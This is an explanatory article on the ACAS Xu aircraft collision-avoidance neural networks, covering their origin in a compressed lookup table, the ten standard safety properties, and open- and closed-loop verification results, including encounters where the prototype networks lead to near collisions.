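# Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance: proving their safety properties and keeping them when the network is changed

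## How a collision-avoidance table became a set of neural networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes dangerously close, issues an advisory, which is an instruction to manoeuvre out of the way. It chooses each advisory using a very large table of scores that engineers compute in advance. In 2016 researchers from Stanford University, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory trained a neural network to reproduce the table for horizontal turns in about a thousandth of the memory. That network and the smaller ones that followed it are research prototypes, not the product that manufacturers are preparing to sell. They also became one of the first test cases for neural network verification, the attempt to prove by computer that a network behaves correctly on every input in a region. More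 recently, researchers have used them to study the harder problem of keeping such a proof valid after someone changes the network.

### From rules to a table

Aviation keeps aircraft apart in layers. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists flight planning first (eastbound flights take odd altitudes, westbound flights even ones), followed by instructions from air traffic controllers. Collision avoidance is the last layer, and it works independently of the controllers, mostly during the final minute before an impending collision. Researchers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the aircraft it must avoid the intruder.

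The collision-avoidance system on airliners is TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), in broad use since the mid-1990s. It follows hand-written rules. TCAS projects both flight paths at constant velocity and alerts the crew if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds. To choose a manoeuvre, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot to respond, and selects the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation. In modelling studies, TCAS cut collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and both crews complied.

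The rules in TCAS work, but they are hard to change. Denser traffic has brought more nuisance alerts, and adjusting one threshold to suppress them can shift the collision risk to other encounters in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support in the early 2010s, replaces the rules with a table. For each encounter state, the table holds a score for every available advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. Versions include ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS on airliners, ACAS Xr for rotorcraft, and ACAS Xu for larger unmanned aircraft.

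Engineers compute the table's costs by modeling the encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The model specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a set of penalties. A collision carries a huge penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. Dynamic programming then fills in the table backwards, from the moment of potential collision to earlier states.

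A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a turn advisory a penalty of 1. In state A, one step before the end, holding course leads to a collision with probability 2%, for an expected penalty of 20. Turning cuts that probability to 0.1%, so its expected penalty is 2, made up of 1 for the advisory and 1 for the remaining risk. Turning is better, so state A has a value of 2. In state B, one step earlier, holding course leads to A with probability 0.3 and otherwise to safety. Waiting is the better choice in B because holding course has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, while turning immediately has a penalty of 1 even if it removes all the risk.

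Real tables also wait to issue advisories, sometimes in ways that look odd to a reader. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues gives a simplified vertical example in which the best action is no advisory even though a collision is imminent, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it by then. The table is optimal on average for the model and penalties its designers chose, but this gives no guarantee about each state.

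### Two gigabytes

ACAS Xa gives only vertical advisories. Unmanned aircraft often climb and descend less well, so ACAS Xu also advises turns. Its table for horizontal advisories needs seven variables to describe an encounter, and one of them, τ, contains all the vertical information.

| Variable | Meaning | Role in the later set of 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | input |
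| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | input |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | input |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | input |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | input |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | selects the network |
| a_prev | previous advisory | selects the network |

There are five advisories: clear of conflict (no avoiding turn needed), weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second).

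Because seven variables have so many combinations, dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes, according to Julian, Lopez and colleagues in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Its developers shrank it by a factor of 180 by removing states where the scores varied smoothly, which left 120 million states with five scores each. At four bytes each, those 600 million scores take up about 2.4 GB.

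A laptop could easily hold a table this size. Avionics hardware must be certified, however, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report concern in *Reluplex* that the table would need too much memory for such hardware. A simpler compression scheme had been enough for the vertical tables of ACAS Xa, but those were much smaller.

Julian and colleagues tried two remedies. One, called origami compression, splits the table into smaller tables and merges those that are nearly identical or mirror images of each other. Its most accurate setting reduced the table to 813 MB and changed the best advisory in only 0.34% of states. Compressing the table to 173 MB changed the best advisory in 11.61% of states. The other remedy replaces the table with a function that approximates it.

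### Training a network to keep the table's preferences

The function was a neural network with seven inputs, six hidden layers and five outputs, each giving the score for one advisory. It had about 600,000 adjustable numbers (weights and biases), which fit in 2.4 MB. Training took four days.

The loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, had to be chosen carefully. Mean squared error, the usual choice, treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Suppose the table gives clear of conflict a cost of 10.0 and weak left a cost of 10.2. A network that outputs 10.15 and 10.05 has a small mean squared error, since each value is off by only 0.15, but weak left now has the lower cost, so the network would order a turn. In many of the table's states, the costs of the best and second-best advisories are about this close.

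Training the network only to name the best advisory would avoid the swap but lose the scores, which the system needs. Because its sensors are imperfect, the system works with a weighted set of possible states and combines the scores across them before choosing an advisory.

Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric squared error, with an extra penalty when the network overestimates the cost of the best advisory or underestimates the cost of any other. These are the two kinds of error that can push the best advisory out of first place. Both errors in the example above get the extra penalty. Outputs of 9.85 and 10.35 would be equally inaccurate but get only the ordinary penalty, since they preserve the order. The extra factor is four times larger for the best advisory than for the rest, because each state has one best advisory and four others.

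The asymmetric loss raised the network's agreement with the table's turning advisories from 72–74% under plain squared error to 90–94%. Over all states, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in only 2.07%, but the order of at least one pair among the five advisories differed in 37.94%. The loss preserves the best advisory but little else in the ranking, which matters for any requirement about which advisory must never rank last.

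In simulation the network did better than the table it was trained on. Over 1.5 million weighted encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) was 1.546 in 10,000 with the table and 1.272 in 10,000 with the network, about 18% lower. The network also produced slightly fewer alerts and reversals of direction. Julian and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the network benefits from being continuous, where the table jumps from one grid point to the next. But some of its advantage may come from the crude way the simulation read the table, which was to take scores from the nearest grid point. The 2025 review describes ACAS X as interpolating between several. Julian and colleagues also caution that the lower alert rate may not carry over to ordinary traffic, because the encounters concentrated on near misses.

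One network evaluation took 0.32 milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a table lookup, although an optimised matrix library reduced the average to 77 microseconds.

### Forty-five small networks

To shorten the lookup time, the developers replaced the single network with 45 separate networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine fixed values of τ. Each network is usually written N(x,y), where x indexes the previous advisory and y the value of τ.

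Each network takes the five remaining variables as inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 units each, and outputs five scores. It has 300 weights and biases in the first hidden layer, 12,750 in the next five and 255 in the output layer, or 13,305 in all. The 45 networks together have about 599,000, almost exactly as many as the single network had, and need less than 3 MB. Using 45 networks instead of one reduces the work per decision because the aircraft evaluates only one of them at a time.

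At each step, the system selects the network that matches the previous advisory and the current τ, feeds it the distance, angles and speeds, and compares its five scores to choose a new advisory. That advisory helps determine which network the system uses at the next step, so an error in one network can cause the system to switch to a different network.

In these 45 networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory. This convention is easy to mistake because the formula in the 2016 paper selects the highest value, although its results section treats the lowest score as best, and some later open-source versions of the networks do choose the highest. The two conventions differ only by a sign, but a requirement written for one is wrong when checked against a network that uses the other.

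### One unit by hand, and linear regions

Each of the 300 hidden units in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero.

For example, a unit might have two inputs with weights 1.5 and 2.0, and a bias of 0.1. For the inputs 0.6 and −0.4, the sum is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the unit outputs 0.2 and counts as active. If the second input changes to −0.6, the sum becomes 0.9 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the unit outputs 0 and is inactive.

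The unit switches along the straight line 1.5a + 2.0b + 0.1 = 0, where a and b are the two inputs. On one side its output is exactly 1.5a + 2.0b + 0.1 and on the other it is zero, so the output is linear on each side.

The same holds for the whole network. Once the set of active units among the 300 is fixed, every layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants. The six layers combined therefore make each score a weighted sum of the five inputs plus a constant. A linear region is a set of inputs that share one pattern of active units. Within a region, checking whether "clear of conflict" can ever score lower than "strong left" only requires solving linear inequalities, which computers can do quickly and exactly.

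The number of regions makes it difficult to prove properties of the network. Three hundred units, each either active or inactive, allow 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Most never occur for any input, but a program that proves something about the network has to deal with all those that do, or find a sound reason to skip them. Because the weights determine both the borders of the regions and the formula inside each, changing a single weight can alter many regions at once.

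### What is in service

Airliners still carry TCAS. The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but three and a half years later nobody had applied for certification under it, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). In 2026 The Air Current reported that the agency had yet to certify a commercial version. A European regulation, published on EUR-Lex, now allows ACAS Xa as an alternative to the latest TCAS logic and exempts unmanned aircraft from having to carry either. As of June 2026, no ACAS Xa systems were in use in Europe, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026).

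ACAS Xu is at an earlier stage. It flew on a NASA test aircraft in 2014. Its performance standard, DO-386, came out in December 2020 (sUAS News, *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386*, 2021), four years after the first neural network paper, so the prototype networks approximate early versions of the tables. They cover only the horizontal tables. The FAA issued the orders that allow certification of ACAS Xu equipment in early 2026, and the manufacturer ACSS told AIN that it plans to certify a product in 2027.

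A certified neural version is very unlikely to exist, since none of this coverage mentions one and ACSS has yet to get ACAS Xu itself certified. The 2025 review, which shares an author with the 2016 paper, still lists neural compression as something research has explored, and says that certifying systems that contain neural networks will probably require new regulatory processes. Under the FAA policy that Maggard sets out, software whose failure could silently produce a wrong or missing advisory must already meet Level B, the second-strictest level of the aviation software standard.

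Simulation alone will not meet that standard for a network. A program can in principle inspect all 600 million entries in the table, but a network also produces an output at every point between them. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot show that no untested input leads to a bad advisory.

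## How the safety properties are written

A proof can cover the inputs that simulation misses, but someone must first state exactly what the network has to do on them. Such a statement is a safety property, and it has two parts: a region of inputs and a set of allowed outputs. A network has the property if every input in the region produces an allowed output. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on correcting networks that break their requirements, writes each property as a pair of sets in this way. With X for the region, Y for the allowed set and f(x) for the five scores that the network gives on input x, the property is:

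*for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.*

Since no program can try every point in the region, verifiers look for a violation instead:

*there is some x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y.*

The negation of a safety property is that some input in the region produces a forbidden output. A single such input proves the negation, and anyone can check it by running the network. If the verifier can show that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region. The negated form also suits the software because it is a list of constraints that one unknown input must satisfy together: the borders of the region, the arithmetic of the network and the inequalities that describe a forbidden output.

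Solvers report SAT (satisfiable) if some input meets all the constraints and UNSAT if none does. Since the constraints describe a violation, UNSAT means that the property holds and SAT means that it fails. The rules of an annual contest between verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), fix this convention. Usage elsewhere is looser. Katz and colleagues follow the convention in the main results of *Reluplex*, but in an appendix they use "property" for any set of constraints on inputs and outputs, and call it satisfiable if some input meets them. Anyone who takes "the property is SAT" to mean that the network satisfies its safety requirement will reverse the meaning of the main results.

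### Ten properties for 45 networks

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the prototype networks, and later papers on verification and repair have reused them. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. Angles are measured counterclockwise and range from −π to π, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left.

In N(x,y), x runs from 1 to 5 and gives the previous advisory: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The index y runs from 1 to 9 and gives τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds. For example, the system uses N(2,3) when the previous advisory was weak left and τ is five seconds. In the last column, the lowest score is the best.

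| No. | Plain meaning | Networks | Input region | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, COC scores below a fixed threshold | all 45 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1,500 |
| 2 | In the same encounters, COC is never the worst advisory | the 36 with x ≥ 2 | as for property 1 | COC score not the highest |
| 3 | With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the system does not advise COC | all except N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC score not the lowest |
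| 4 | The same, for an intruder straight ahead that flies the same way but slower | as for property 3 | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int 700 to 800 | COC score not the lowest |
| 5 | For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | N(1,1) | ρ 250 to 400; θ 0.2 to 0.4; ψ −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100 to 400; v_int 0 to 400 | strong right lowest |
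| 6 | For an intruder far enough away, the advisory is COC | N(1,1) | ρ 12,000 to 62,000; θ 0.7 to π or −π to −0.7; ψ −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100 to 1,200; v_int 0 to 1,200 | COC lowest |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, the system never advises a strong turn | N(1,9) | ρ 0 to 60,760; θ and ψ −π to π; v_own 100 to 1,200; v_int 0 to 1,200 | neither strong left nor strong right lowest |
| 8 | With large vertical separation after a weak left, the system advises COC or continues the weak left | N(2,9) | ρ 0 to 60,760; θ −π to −0.75π; ψ −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds 600 to 1,200 | COC or weak left lowest |
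| 9 | A nearby intruder turns a previous weak right into a strong left | N(3,3) | ρ 2,000 to 7,000; θ −0.4 to −0.14; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 100 to 150; v_int 0 to 150 | strong left lowest |
| 10 | For a far-away intruder, the advisory is COC | N(4,5) | ρ 36,000 to 60,760; θ 0.7 to π; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 900 to 1,200; v_int 600 to 1,200 | COC lowest |

Properties 1 and 2 constrain the scores but do not determine which advisory the network gives. A network satisfies property 2 as long as at least one other advisory scores worse than COC, so it can still advise a needless turn.

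Papers also differ in which networks they check. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 problems. Some of these problems use networks that Katz and colleagues left out of properties 2, 3 and 4 in 2017, so two papers can report different numbers of violations and both be correct.

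### Property 3 in full

Property 3 concerns an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of the ownship's nose. The intruder's relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of head-on (π radians). The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

Let y₁ to y₅ be the scores for COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The property requires at least one of the four turns to score lower than COC. A counterexample is therefore an input that meets all of the following constraints, with the upper limits on speed and heading taken from the networks' input range:

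- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π
- 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200
- 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200
- y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0, y₁ − y₃ ≤ 0, y₁ − y₄ ≤ 0 and y₁ − y₅ ≤ 0

The last line holds when no turn scores lower than COC. It counts a tie as a violation.

Suppose that, for some input in the region, the scores are 14.2 for COC, 15.0 and 14.9 for the weak turns, 14.6 for strong left and 14.1 for strong right (invented numbers). Strong right has a lower score than COC, so this input is not a counterexample. If the score for strong right rises to 14.3, COC has the lowest score, so all four inequalities hold and the property fails. The property doesn't specify the direction or strength of the turn, so a network that chose a weak left here would also pass.

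Property 3 includes only headings just below π, even though π and −π are the same direction. An intruder with a heading of −3.10 therefore falls outside the region, although it is as close to head-on as one with a heading of 3.10.

Other properties need several searches. Property 5 requires strong right to have the lowest score, so it fails if COC, weak left, weak right or strong left scores lower. A solver that handles only constraints that must all hold at once has to search for each of these four cases separately, and the property is proved only if no search finds a counterexample. Property 6 has the same kind of output condition, but its input region is in two pieces, one on each side of the aircraft, so it needs eight searches. Property 8 needs three, because in a counterexample weak right, strong left or strong right must score below both COC and weak left.

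### How much of the input space the properties cover

The bounds of property 7 span the networks' full range of inputs, so they can serve as a yardstick for the other regions. For property 3 the shares are:

| Input | Width in property 3 | Full width | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 300 ft | 60,760 ft | 0.494% |
| θ | 0.12 rad | 6.283 rad | 1.91% |
| ψ | 0.0416 rad | 6.283 rad | 0.662% |
| v_own | 220 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 20% |
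| v_int | 240 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s | 20% |

The region's share of the whole space is the product of the five fractions, 0.00494 × 0.0191 × 0.00662 × 0.2 × 0.2, which is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one part in 40 million.

Properties 1 and 2 restrict only three inputs and cover about 0.02% of the input space, calculated as (4,812 / 60,760) × (55 / 1,100) × (60 / 1,200). Property 4 fixes the heading at zero, so its region has no volume. Property 5 covers about one part in 180 million. Apart from property 7, property 8 covers the most, at about 0.11%.

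Forty of the 45 networks have no properties beyond the first four, which leaves more than 99.9% of their inputs without any requirement. N(1,1) has two more of its own, but its properties together cover only about 0.07% of its inputs.

Volume is a crude measure because real encounters are not spread evenly over the input space, and an error in property 3's small box could matter far more than one when the intruder is ten miles away. The calculation still shows how narrow a proof can be, since a proof of property 3 does not cover the same intruder at 2,000 feet.

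### When a failed property is the wrong property

Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they checked violated property 2, but they judged the behaviour acceptable. They explained that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may advise something other than "clear of conflict" (COC) even when the intruder is far away. The risk is also low, because the intruder is slow and more than ten miles away, so the likely result is a needless turn.

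A bias towards the previous advisory would explain only part of the violation. It would put that one advisory ahead of COC, but property 2 fails only if COC scores worst of all five. After a strong left, the bias does not explain why strong right would also score better than COC. The rest may come from the training loss, which in the earlier single network did little to preserve the ranking below the best advisory. The later networks may have the same weakness.

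The number of violations is uncertain. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, reports that the counterexamples for N(4,2) and N(5,3) were false and came from rounding in Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues had used, leaving 33 violations. Two later papers, *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), give 34. The latter counts over all 45 networks, so the extra violation may be in a network outside the original 36.

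A count of failing networks also does not show how often each one fails. On N(2,7), *The #DNN-Verification Problem* finds at least 23,547 violating points with inputs rounded to three decimal places, whereas an ordinary verifier would return a single counterexample.

Researchers still treat violations of property 2 as defects to repair, largely because so many networks violate it. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* takes its 34 ACAS Xu repair cases from this property for that reason. Success on these cases is evidence that a repair method can enforce a stated requirement, but much weaker evidence that it makes an aircraft safer, because the researchers who wrote the property accepted the behaviour that violates it.

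Property 2 is also easy to misstate, because "maximal" here means "worst" but is easily read as "best". *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the property as forbidding COC as the optimal action, and calls an output unsafe when COC has the lowest score. On that reading, a network would fail if it advised COC when the only other aircraft was slow and ten miles away.

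The error is probably only in the description. For N(1,6), the network the system uses when the previous advisory was COC, Li and colleagues find that the output is safe with a probability of at least 98%. If they had tested the misstated property, this result would mean that the network almost never advises COC for a distant, slow intruder, which is hard to believe. Property 12 in the ReluVal paper is a third version, which requires COC to have the lowest score in the same encounters.

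The failure of property 8 is different because the fault lies in the network, not the requirement. The property requires the network to advise COC or weak left when the previous advisory was weak left, loss of vertical separation is 100 seconds away, and the intruder is behind and to the right, flying roughly the same way. Katz and colleagues found an input on which N(2,9) advised neither, and its output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The original table complies with property 8, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

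A network can also satisfy a property whose purpose is doubtful. In property 3 the aircraft close at 1,940 to 2,400 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. For 32 of the 42 networks the property covers, τ is five seconds or more, so the aircraft would pass each other well before they lost vertical separation. A turn would then be at most a precaution against a wrong estimate of τ. Boniol and colleagues found that the tables do not advise COC in these encounters, so the property at least matches the system that the networks imitate.

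### The table as the specification

Hand-written properties don't constrain the network's output for most inputs. The alternative is to require the network to agree with the table everywhere. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) treats the table as the formal specification and cuts the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines. For each box, a verifier checks whether the advisories the network can produce there are consistent with the table's. The tables that Boniol and colleagues use have 41 distances, 39 values for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds, which gives 40 × 38 × 38 × 11 × 11, or about 7 million, boxes for each network.

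A table gives scores only at its grid points, so a specification based on one also needs a rule for inputs between those points. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) avoids the need for this rule by rounding every input, before it reaches the network, to a grid that includes the table's points. This leaves finitely many inputs, and a program can check them all. The result applies to the network together with the rounding step, so that step has to stay in place on the aircraft.

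The networks agree least with the tables where errors matter most, in states where the table orders a turn. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table advises COC, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it orders a turn. An overall average would hide this gap because COC fills most of the table.

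Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of tables. The tables in the comparison hold about 90 million states for each previous advisory, or 450 million in all, while the table that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million. So the networks are probably being compared with a different version of the tables from the one they were trained on.

Requiring a network to agree with its table has a drawback, because it treats the table as correct by definition. In simulation, the single network of 2016 had a lower collision risk than its table, but a strict agreement test would count every useful departure from the table as an error. Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables themselves and found that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 fail for some previous advisories. They ask whether the ground truth is the table's decisions or the higher-level requirements.

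The conflict is smaller than it looks. Katz and colleagues stated properties 5 and 7 only for cases where the previous advisory was COC, and the tables satisfy both properties in those cases. They fail only after other advisories. Properties 1 and 2 fail within their original scope, but both concern scores, and the encoding that Boniol and colleagues checked keeps only the winning advisory. Boniol and colleagues must have tested some restatement of these two properties, so their result is weak evidence that the tables violate the originals.

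### Properties that a box cannot express

Nearly all of the ten properties set separate limits on each input, so the region each one covers is a box. Some reasonable requirements relate one input to another. Boniol and colleagues add one as property 11, which requires the system to advise COC if the intruder is behind, on nearly the same heading and no faster than the ownship. The condition v_int ≤ v_own cuts the square of possible speeds along its diagonal, so the region is not a box. Many small boxes can approximate it, but some will always cross the diagonal. The tables satisfy property 11 whatever the previous advisory was.

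Restricting the inputs to a box is more a common practice than a limit of the theory. The condition v_int ≤ v_own is linear, and the general form of property that Katz and colleagues define allows any linear constraints on the inputs. The competition's specification format did not support such constraints until its second version, which Ladner and colleagues describe as new in 2026.

Robustness requirements relate the network's outputs at different inputs. A network is locally robust at a chosen point if it gives the same advisory for every input within a distance δ of that point. Because δ limits the change in each input separately, these inputs still form a box. A network is globally robust if, for any two inputs within δ of each other, each of the five scores differs by at most ε. To express this, Katz and colleagues place two copies of the network side by side and constrain the gap between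 their inputs. The second copy doubles the number of ReLU units to 600 for an ACAS Xu network, and the search has to cover the whole input space. They could prove global robustness only for small networks.

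## Whether the proved properties prevent collisions

Each of the ten properties is an open-loop check, meaning that it applies to one output of one network. But whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of outputs, because the system issues an advisory every second, both aircraft move before the next one, and each advisory helps determine which network the system uses next. A closed-loop check follows both aircraft through the whole encounter.

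Property 3 shows how little an open-loop proof may cover. It describes aircraft approaching each other so fast that they cross its 300-foot band of distances in about 0.15 seconds. The system decides only once a second, so in most such encounters it never runs a network while the aircraft are inside the region the proof covers. Property 5 covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, and only on N(1,1), the network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. Aircraft that close without vertical separation have already had a near mid-air collision by the usual definition.

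A network's outputs can also each be correct without together changing the aircraft's course much. Properties 3 and 4 require a turn but don't specify its direction, so a system that alternated between left and right would satisfy both while the aircraft stayed roughly on course.

### A model of the encounter

A closed-loop check needs a model of how the aircraft fly. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) uses one that favours the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. When the advisory is clear of conflict (COC), the ownship flies straight. Real encounters are harder, but a safe system should at least avoid collisions under these conditions.

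The state consists of eight numbers, the position and velocity of each aircraft along two axes. If the advisory sets a turn rate of c radians per second, the ownship moves according to:

*dx/dt = v_x, dy/dt = v_y, dv_x/dt = −c·v_y, dv_y/dt = c·v_x*

The last two equations rotate the velocity without changing the speed. The equations are linear because c stays constant between advisories. Each advisory therefore has a fixed matrix that gives the exact state one second later, and the inverse of that matrix gives the exact state one second earlier.

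The time until loss of vertical separation, τ, either stays at zero because the aircraft are at the same altitude, or counts down by one each second. An encounter starts with the intruder more than 60,760 feet away, just outside the networks' range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if the horizontal distance is below 500 feet when τ is zero. The model checks for this only once a second.

### Searching backwards from a collision

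Encounters can start in a vast number of ways, but collision states all lie within a 500-foot circle. Bak and Tran therefore start from the collisions and work backwards:

1. They place the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divide all possible collision states into small sets by position, speed and ownship heading. Their coarsest grid uses steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. With five possible previous advisories and two cases for τ, this gives 1,267,200 sets.
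2. For each set, they assume the advisory that led to it and apply the inverse matrix, which gives every state the aircraft could have been in one second earlier.
3. They check whether the system would really have issued that advisory in those states. To make the check finite, they round each state to a grid before it reaches the network, then run all five networks that could have been in use on every rounded state that overlaps the set.
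4. They discard the states where the network gives a different advisory and repeat the process with the rest. If nothing remains, no encounter leads to that collision. If some states lie beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in one.

The search analyses a slightly different system because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay each encounter they find on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft then miss each other, they halve one of the grid steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually yields either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision for the original one.

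### Four encounters that end in collisions

The search usually found collisions in less than a minute, even on the coarsest grid, and collisions also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail. The last column below is calculated from the aircraft's starting positions and speeds.

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Final distance with the networks | Closest distance if neither aircraft turned |
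|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ownship | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft, after 58 s | about 490 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft, after 61 s | about 4,300 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498.5 ft, after 75 s | about 4,700 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | under 500 ft, after about 159 s | under 100 ft |

In the tail chase, the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind on a course that would miss the ownship by 4,300 feet. The networks advise COC for seven seconds, then advise right turns until the ownship is in the intruder's path. Bak and Tran point out that the usual risk measure can hide such cases because it compares the total number of collisions with and without the system.

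The networks also cause the collision with the fast ownship. If neither aircraft had turned, they would have passed each other 36 seconds before losing vertical separation and been about ten miles apart when they lost it. Instead, the ownship turned right for 70 seconds and ended 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. This case is the least certain of the four. Bak and Tran list 50 seconds, not 40, as the sixth value of τ, which changes which network is used for about ten seconds of the encounter.

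The slow ownship was already on a collision course, and Bak and Tran suggest that the networks' range is too short for it to turn away in time. The starting conditions point to a different cause, which is that the networks had enough time but ordered right turns. A strong left turn for 20 seconds from the first alert, followed by straight flight, would have left the aircraft nearly 3,900 feet apart.

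With the slow intruder, the likely cause is a jump in one of the inputs. As the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, its bearing changes from −π to π, although its real direction barely changes. At that moment the advisory switches from weak left to strong right.

Most of these speeds are extreme. An intruder at 1,100 feet per second is flying at about the speed of sound at sea level, while the slow ownships are below 85 knots. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, sampled evenly over the operating range. On average, 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision, all with intruders flying at 927 feet per second (about 550 knots) or faster. With τ counting down, another 150 million runs produced only about seven collisions. The failures are rare under this sampling, but the slow-intruder case shows that they also occur at ordinary speeds.

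The paper's claim, as its title states, covers only an early prototype of ACAS Xu, not later versions. Bak and Tran did not run the original table on these encounters, so the faults could come from the table or from the networks' imperfect copy of it.

With the ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a search of 3.7 million sets took about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision, which proves safety for that part of the operating range. The proof applies to the rounded system, and only to the instants the model checks. Aircraft that close at more than 1,000 feet per second can cross the whole collision circle between two checks, so the search could miss a collision. This gap does not affect the four collisions, because in each one the aircraft are too close at a checked instant.

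In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) developed a method to bound the aircraft's positions at every moment between decisions. They also had each advisory take effect one second after the measurement it depends on, to allow for computing time. But their ACAS Xu test case is much narrower. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, at 700 and 600 feet per second, and the intruder first appears 8,000 feet away.

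### Working forwards from first detection

A forward search starts with every state in which an encounter could begin and computes where the aircraft could go. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) applied one to HorizontalCAS, an open-source system they modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 units, and uses fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder.

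They divided the input space into 74.1 million cells and used the verifier ReluVal to find which advisories each network could give anywhere in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. From every cell the aircraft could occupy, the search then applied each possible advisory and marked all the cells the aircraft could reach a second later. The search continued after τ reached zero, because the aircraft might stay at the same altitude. After another 115 seconds the set of reachable cells stopped changing, so the result holds for all later times.

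The search found no state closer than 1,046 feet to a collision. This margin also rules out a collision between checks, since the aircraft cannot close by more than 385 feet in a second. The method deliberately overestimates which states are reachable by assuming that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. A proof of safety therefore holds for the actual networks, but a collision found in the search may not be possible with them.

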